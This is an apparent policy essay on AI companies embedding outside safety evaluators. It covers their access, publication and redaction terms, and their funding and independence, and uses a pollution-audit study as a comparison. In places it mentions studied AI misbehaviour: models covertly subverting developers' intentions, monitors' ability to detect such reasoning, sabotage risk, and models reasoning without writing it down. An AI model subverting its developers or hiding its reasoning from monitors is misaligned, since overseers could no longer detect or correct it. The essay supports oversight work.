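Assessments could run in parallel and last for weeks or months. OpenAI wanted each one to have a clearly agreed scope, with access proportionate to that scope and subject to legal, security and intellectual property limits. This is a weaker promise than Altman's, because an employee doesn't have to renegotiate access for each question.

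On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The one-page accord is voluntary and leaves open how the reviews should work. A company could presumably satisfy it with either a brief annual audit or a permanent team in its research department.

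### Who controls the published findings

On 13 October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources, who knew about the negotiations, said the companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals. The parties had discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

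Anthropic said the report did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other.

OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. OpenAI could still closely control particular passages. Reuters had also seen a contract, of a kind AI companies already use, that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

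As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control, according to the two sources. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had apparently softened, according to one of them. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

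The sources date the change to at least five days before the article, so the press coverage does not seem to have caused it, although Reuters may already have been asking questions. The evaluators' public letter and Amodei's own promise had also made strict control awkward to defend. None of the accounts describes a similar change at OpenAI in early October.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the risk of misaligned models. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

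Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions only of information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR's right to criticise redactions gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. If METR wrote that the company had removed a passage for no good reason, readers would probably assume the worst. But they would have to take METR's word, because it can't show them the passage. The right is also useful only if METR is willing to irritate its host.

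METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Reuters describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

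SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish when the review is finished.

Faculty's position is less clear. Its planned work includes testing models, attacking their safeguards and checking whether they behave as intended. Anthropic introduced Faculty as an embedded evaluator, but a month later described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Since Anthropic also keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators, Faculty probably has first-tier publication rights for now. Anthropic was also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

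A probationary tier makes practical sense because an evaluator that misunderstands how a company trains its models can publish an alarming mistake, which the company can correct more easily if it comments before publication. But requiring the company's approval goes further than letting it comment, because the company can withhold approval from an accurate report. The requirement also means the public will learn least from the newest evaluators, whose judgement it has had little chance to assess.

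### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reported that OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi wrote that OpenAI's post didn't mention Altman's September pledge, and welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell well short of employee-level access.

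Apollo has the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

In the first stage, Apollo will see selected models and training checkpoints, training data, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. This comes close to the training-run assessments that Apollo has called for since Opus 4. Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detection.

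METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the study is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two organisations have only provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the training run is still going, and so whether METR's findings could change it or only the next one.

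Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi thinks this looks like contract work. That seems fair, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Critics objected most to the limits on conversation. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said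 employees "tell you what you're missing".

Apollo also can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing a misremembered remark as fact. But Apollo would now need the same confirmation or proof before repeating remarks like those OpenAI's researchers volunteered to investigators in August about earlier message boards. The rule came after OpenAI dismissed three researchers following a dispute over sharing information, so staff may be cautious even in approved conversations.

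Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide much of what the assessors investigate, or give each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral. But Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, made a similar criticism, calling Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

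OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to people OpenAI hasn't approved. A pilot is a reasonable way to start, and OpenAI has offered access to training records that most outside testers never see. The pilot would be easier to accept as a first step if OpenAI had published a date for the employee-like access that Altman promised.

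Google, Meta and SpaceXAI signed the same accord as OpenAI, but coverage of the two programmes describes no equivalent at those companies, though they may have made arrangements that haven't attracted attention. Google and Meta let METR study their most capable internal models in early 2026, as part of the four-company exercise on internal AI agents. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites executives' calls for embedding, including posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, but cites nobody from Meta.

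### The evaluators' own conditions

The Forum, an industry group, published its open letter on 18 September, setting out five minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have since signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI. All signed in a personal capacity. Some work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, so they would benefit from better terms.

| The Forum's condition | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
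|---|---|---|
| Meaningful independence and full editorial control | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories | Redaction of confidential information |
| Several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints | METR at the top tier, others with less access | Four, each on a different subject |
| Openness about methods, access and findings, with time-limited redactions and direct contact with the board | METR can criticise redactions; no time limit or line to the board described | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
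| Protection from retaliation | None described | A process for disputes, but no specific protection described |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged staff, except for customers' and other outsiders' data | Close, but without model architecture or privileged legal information | Selected material and approved staff |

Faculty has trouble meeting the first condition, which rules out evaluators whose organisation does other significant business with the company. OpenAI does better on the second condition, at least in having four assessors. But the Forum also wants evaluators to explain where their conclusions differ, and the four are studying such different subjects that they may rarely have conclusions to compare.

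Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture goes beyond the exceptions the Forum allows. The exclusion may not matter much for a review of incidents or staff practices, but it could matter more for judging whether staff would notice a dangerous plan, since some architectures might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

The fourth condition is that evaluators are protected from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding after an unflattering report. It doesn't mention the employees who speak to them. The fifth is that evaluators can have candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but an employee who fears dismissal may not be candid even in private.

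AEF-1, the voluntary standard for testing conditions, works mainly through disclosure. It lists questions about the conditions of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have used it. Following it didn't get SecureBio more time with GPT-6 Astra, but it did put the shortfall on record. The Forum offers AEF-1 as one example of terms that others could standardise and enforce, and says far more work is needed.

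Under its own norms, Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company, and turns down work that would misrepresent its research. Its agreement with OpenAI guards against such misrepresentation fairly well. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo also shares sensitive information with as few people as practical, which should reassure a company worried about leaks.

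### The case for trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to protect some of this information. Knowing how a company trains its models could save a competitor months of work, and a detailed account of weak safeguards could help an attacker. Anthropic also argues that it can show evaluators more because it doesn't have to show the public everything. On this view, METR sees the evidence and gives the public its reasoned conclusions.

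METR now works inside Anthropic and also assesses OpenAI. A METR employee who moved between the two could unintentionally reveal one company's methods to the other, perhaps by asking an unusually well-informed question. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which seem sensible. A total ban on working for two companies would limit the choice of evaluators, since there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and would make it harder to compare companies.

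Evaluators have secrets too, such as the test details that Apollo kept from Anthropic in 2025. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue that both sides need protection. An embedded team could run private tests on the company's own machines, but it would need assurance that nobody would copy the tests.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Competitors would value knowing how fast AI is speeding up a company's research, and the public would need that information to judge the risk of models improving themselves. Redacting only categories of information that both sides agreed on beforehand is better than case-by-case approval, because a written category is harder to stretch to cover an embarrassing result. An independent arbiter for disputed redactions would be better still, but neither company's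 published terms clearly provide one.

### What access proves

Evaluators can see a great deal and still establish little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) draws this distinction and discusses how to make evaluators' results useful now that companies have promised them access. The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the problem, because the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote in August that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and that the field lacks good methods for understanding the aims of many AI agents working together.

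More time and better access would help more with the first problem than with the second. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about situations outside the test. An embedded evaluator therefore has to show how its evidence supports a conclusion about behaviour it hasn't observed. If Apollo finds no attempted subversion in OpenAI's internal records, readers will need to know how many records it searched and how often its method would have missed an attempt. One way to measure the miss rate is to plant known examples among the records and count how many the evaluator finds.

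METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the closest thing to a first report by an embedded team. It is an imperfect test of the new terms, because METR must have started its 11 weeks of work well before the 15 October announcement. But it shows how much close access can add, since METR used internal evidence to question Anthropic's own view of its models. The conclusion is clear and unwelcome, but Anthropic's redactions mean readers have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

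OpenAI's assessors had only just begun in late November. If Apollo's four months started with the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027.

### Must anyone respond before a release?

Neither company's published terms require it to respond to an embedded evaluator's finding before releasing a model, and the Forum's five conditions don't either. The closest condition is prompt, unfiltered communication with the board, which would at least stop a manager from withholding a bad result. A week after Anthropic's announcement, Just Security published *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, in which Aswad (2026) raised a similar doubt, asking whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight.

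This problem existed before companies embedded evaluators. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) warned that policy proposals did not ensure that evaluation results would lead to action to keep unsafe products off the market. The LessWrong post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* is harsher, describing evaluators as subordinates who depend on companies for access and hope their work will be useful. METR's November assessment is evidence against the idea that dependent evaluators will only report what their hosts want to hear, but it doesn't answer the rest of the criticism, since Anthropic was free to decide how to respond to METR's finding.

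Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only warn Anthropic's staff, and later the public, and then rely on the company's own safety policy. Some findings have force under that policy because Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time it reaches the threshold METR examined, but Anthropic also decides whether it has reached that threshold.

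OpenAI's principle of allowing time to fix a problem before publication could leave people using a model before they learn of its faults. If an evaluator reports a fault on Monday and has to wait a month before publishing, OpenAI could launch the model on Friday without breaking the principle. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but the company could promise not to release the affected model until it has fixed the fault or the waiting period has ended.

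A company could also promise that whoever approves a release will first reply in writing to every finding the embedded evaluators consider serious. That person could still disagree and go ahead. The evaluators would be well placed to confirm that the company had followed the rule, which would resemble the requirement in English law that an authority conscientiously consider the responses to a consultation. Companies might object that an evaluator could delay a launch by calling everything serious. Limiting the number of such findings, or setting a short deadline for raising them, would prevent most of this delay.

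Embedded evaluators could also examine how a company uses their findings, which outsiders have rarely been able to see. Thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's first four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. For that assessment, Transluce should receive information on how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release models.

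## Who chooses, pays and publishes the reviewer

Embedded evaluators see more than other reviewers, but the company they examine still chooses them. In many cases, OpenAI can also approve individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones. Both sides benefit from a smooth review, whether or not it is accurate. The best evidence of how much these incentives can distort a review comes from factory inspections in India.

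### What a company gets out of a review

A company may learn about a fault before its customers or an attacker finds it. This gain disappears if the company ignores the finding.

A respected reviewer's name in a system card could also reassure customers and investors even if the review changed nothing, because they rarely see what the company does with the findings. Vals, a start-up that tests models on legal, financial and programming work, says clients use its results to decide which model to adopt, according to Inc. Russia. Its co-founder expects independent testing to become more important to investors as AI companies list on stock exchanges.

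An outside review also gives a company some legal protection, even if the company changes nothing in response. A company that signed the European code of practice meets its duty to involve outside evaluators just by involving them. However, a written warning that the company ignored could help someone who later sues it prove that it knew of the danger. A company that doesn't intend to change anything therefore has a reason to ask reviewers narrow questions.

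How a company sets up a review is weak evidence of what it wants from it. A company that mainly wants to find faults should start early and hire the reviewer most likely to find embarrassing ones, while one that mainly wants reassurance can settle for a famous reviewer, a narrow scope and a late start. But a narrow scope can also have an honest reason. OpenAI, for example, wanted advice on gpt-oss that it could carry out within three weeks.

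### What a reviewer stands to gain and lose

Reviewers want influence, income and access to the next model, and companies can withhold all three. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Reviewers then have to decide which terms they can accept with dignity.

METR has been unusually open about its ties to the companies it reviews. It disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of their staff, and some people who worked on its early 2026 report on four companies had close personal relationships with company employees. METR wrote in that report that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly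 relevant. That could be ordinary editorial care, but METR listed it among the effects of needing good relations. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, which a customer or regulator would want.

Other ties between reviewers and AI companies are harder to avoid. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that assessors may own shares in an AI company where they used to work, or later take a job at one they assessed. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably come into contact with the people under review.

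The main pressure in the other direction is reputation, because people may not believe a reviewer that has endorsed a bad decision. But this penalty is slow and uncertain, since someone has to be harmed, and someone else has to trace the harm to the decision and remember who endorsed it, whereas a company can refuse access to its next model within weeks. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud there.

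Reputation also works only if the public can tell good reviewers from bad ones. At a 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said there was no clear framework for judging which evaluators were trustworthy, and on which subjects. Reviewers' bias need not always favour the company. For example, a charity whose donors worry about AI could attract more money by finding danger.

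METR saw early that its name could give false reassurance. After it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, some people took it for an auditor. METR replied that it "should not be considered to have 'audited'" either model. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally expected its work to inform the decision to release the models. OpenAI had not given METR the final version of GPT-4 or let it retrain the versions it had. By correcting the impression, METR gave up some prestige and weakened the reassurance the companies were getting from its name.

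### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in this study hired and paid a certified private firm to do the audit. The regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could often buy an audit for less than it cost to measure the pollution, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

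Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their study covered 473 plants over two years. They chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, enough to cover real measurements. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
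3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings. The auditors knew about the rechecks but not when or where they would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the other plants to measure how honest auditors were under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, an air pollutant, the auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

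The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come just from more honest firms joining the scheme.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties, which made an honest report a serious threat only to the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit.

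The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They also warn that the gains might shrink over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

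### What carries over to AI

Gujarat already had a legal duty to audit, certified auditors and penalties for lying, but its audits were still unreliable, so a new audit law may not be enough. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, would create a market for independent verification and draw in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. It might, but plants in Gujarat used their market for auditors to shop for lenient ones.

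In Gujarat, the same audit firms behaved differently under different terms, and AI reviewers probably would too. This suggests that a reviewer's honesty depends partly on who hires and pays it, even if its staff stay the same. But no one has shown that AI evaluators invent results the way Gujarat's auditors did. Any bias in AI reviews is more likely to affect what the reviewer agrees to examine and how strongly it words its findings.

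Rechecks would be harder to copy. A second visit to a chimney produces a number to compare with the first. An AI company could let a second evaluator rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same saved version of a model. That would work for a test such as a biology exam, but not for METR's judgement that the risk of sabotage is "very low", because there is no independent measurement to compare it with.

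AI reviewers also need longer than plant auditors to learn about the company. An auditor in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each plant, whereas METR needed 11 weeks to study how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time when they first have to learn a client's affairs.

The Gujarat audits and AI reviews differ most in what happens after an honest report. Gujarat's regulator received the audits and could close a plant, but most AI reviewers report to the company they review. If AI companies respond to incentives as the plants did, better terms for reviewers would make their reports more accurate but change few releases unless companies also faced consequences for an unfavorable report.

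### One published pass out of three

Even an honest review can mislead if the company decides afterwards whether to publish it. The following example is invented, including all its numbers.

If a safe model passes a review 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time, a pass triples the odds that the model is safe, provided the company has to publish the result either way. A reader who started with even odds would now put the chance that the model is safe at 75%.

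Now the company runs three independent reviews in private and publishes one pass. A safe model fails all three only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so the company can publish a pass for 99.9% of safe models. An unsafe model fails all three 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the company can publish a pass for 65.7% of unsafe ones. A published pass is now only about 1.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, down from 3 times, and the same reader should raise their estimate that the model is safe only to 60%. With ten private reviews, a published pass would be almost no evidence of safety.

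Each of the three reviewers did the same honest work as before, and the published report could have exactly the same wording. Readers would learn much more from seeing all three results.

| Passes out of three | Chance if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Effect on the odds that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 2.7% | multiplied by 27 |
| 2 | 24.3% | 18.9% | multiplied by 1.3 |
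| 1 | 2.7% | 44.1% | divided by 16 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 34.3% | divided by 343 |

A single published pass could come from any of the first three rows, including one that should worry the reader.

The example assumes that the reviews are independent. If all three evaluators used the same tests, they would tend to reach the same verdict, and the company would gain less by trying again. If a company runs only one review and publishes the result only when it passes, a published pass still multiplies the odds of safety by three. But the public never sees the failures, each of which would have divided those odds by seven.

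There is no public evidence that an AI company has collected reviews and withheld the bad ones, but several arrangements would allow it. The four companies in METR's early 2026 exercise could have withdrawn without anyone being told. Google tried out a way for evaluators to test its Gemini model without seeing the model's weights or showing Google their questions. One evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for the model, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The missing score is no reason to suspect a bad result, since Google and the institute were also trying out the method, but the public would see the same thing if the result had been terrible.

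### Who pays the evaluators now

Developers mostly choose their own evaluators. The field is small, and many of the organisations in it are nonprofits. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, and Vals has 25 employees. Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR's fundraising limits its recruiting, especially given the salaries AI companies offer.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It is funded mainly by donations, and the supporters it names include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from employees of leading AI companies within limits, such as keeping them below half of its funding, but it no longer takes them. But it still uses large amounts of free computing from the companies.

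People still dispute METR's independence even though it refuses fees. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, and other critics object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Donors can have interests too, but METR did contradict Anthropic in November, which would have been harder if Anthropic had been paying its salaries.

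Other evaluators take money from the industry. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and runs tests of mathematical ability, gets most of its income from grants and donations, but its *Support us* page says it also receives funding from large AI companies such as Google. Model developers pay Vals to test their models. Its co-founder compares this to a student paying to sit the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because developers, unlike students, can choose among rival examiners. Vals does keep its questions secret, which stops developers from training a model on the answers.

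Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's embedded work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic said that it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

### Pooled money, assigned reviewers and promised publication

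With pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund and an independent body would pay the reviewers, so no company could stop paying a reviewer because of a bad report. Germany's TÜV inspection system is an old precedent. It grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after a boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865. As the insurer, the association stood to lose money if it passed a dangerous boiler. An insurer would struggle to do the same for AI, since nobody knows how to price the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

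The industry could afford a pool. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is about $200 million a year from Anthropic alone, more than ten times CAISI's budget. Agreeing on who should run the fund would be harder. If contributions were voluntary, a company could threaten to leave, while government money would expose reviewers to political pressure. A pool also wouldn't guarantee reviewers access to models. METR takes no fees, but it still needs the companies' permission to see their models.

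If a third party assigned reviewers, companies couldn't shop for a lenient one. The main drawback is that a company would have to show its secrets to people it hadn't chosen. With so few evaluators, a purely random draw could also assign a biologist to judge a hacking test. The third party could instead draw from a short list of qualified evaluators and let the company object to one for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest or weak security. With longer assignments, reviewers would start afresh less often but would have more time to become friendly with the staff.

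Agreeing on publication in advance would probably be the easiest change, and two willing parties could start right away. Before each review begins, they would announce it, what it covers and when the findings will appear. A company could still commission three reviews and publish one, but readers would know about the other two and could ask for them. Some agreements already do part of this, including METR's publication rights at Anthropic and the two reports Apollo has promised on OpenAI. The parties would need an exception for security flaws that attackers could use. Companies might also respond by commissioning fewer reviews, or by asking their most awkward questions in unannounced, informal conversations.

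Paying for accuracy would be the hardest to arrange. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out any reward that depends on an evaluator's findings, which could be misread as ruling out Gujarat's bonus too. That bonus depended on whether a recheck agreed with the auditor's reading, so it rewarded accuracy whether the news was good or bad. In AI, a similar bonus would work only for tests that a second evaluator could repeat, and repeating them would take up the time of evaluators, who are already scarce.

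Duflo and colleagues thought the parts of their reform depended on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could simply pocket a higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant. Rechecks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business. A pool for AI reviews would have the same weakness if each company could still choose which evaluator the pool paid. The audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market the researchers knew of, so AI companies would be agreeing to something that other industries have avoided.
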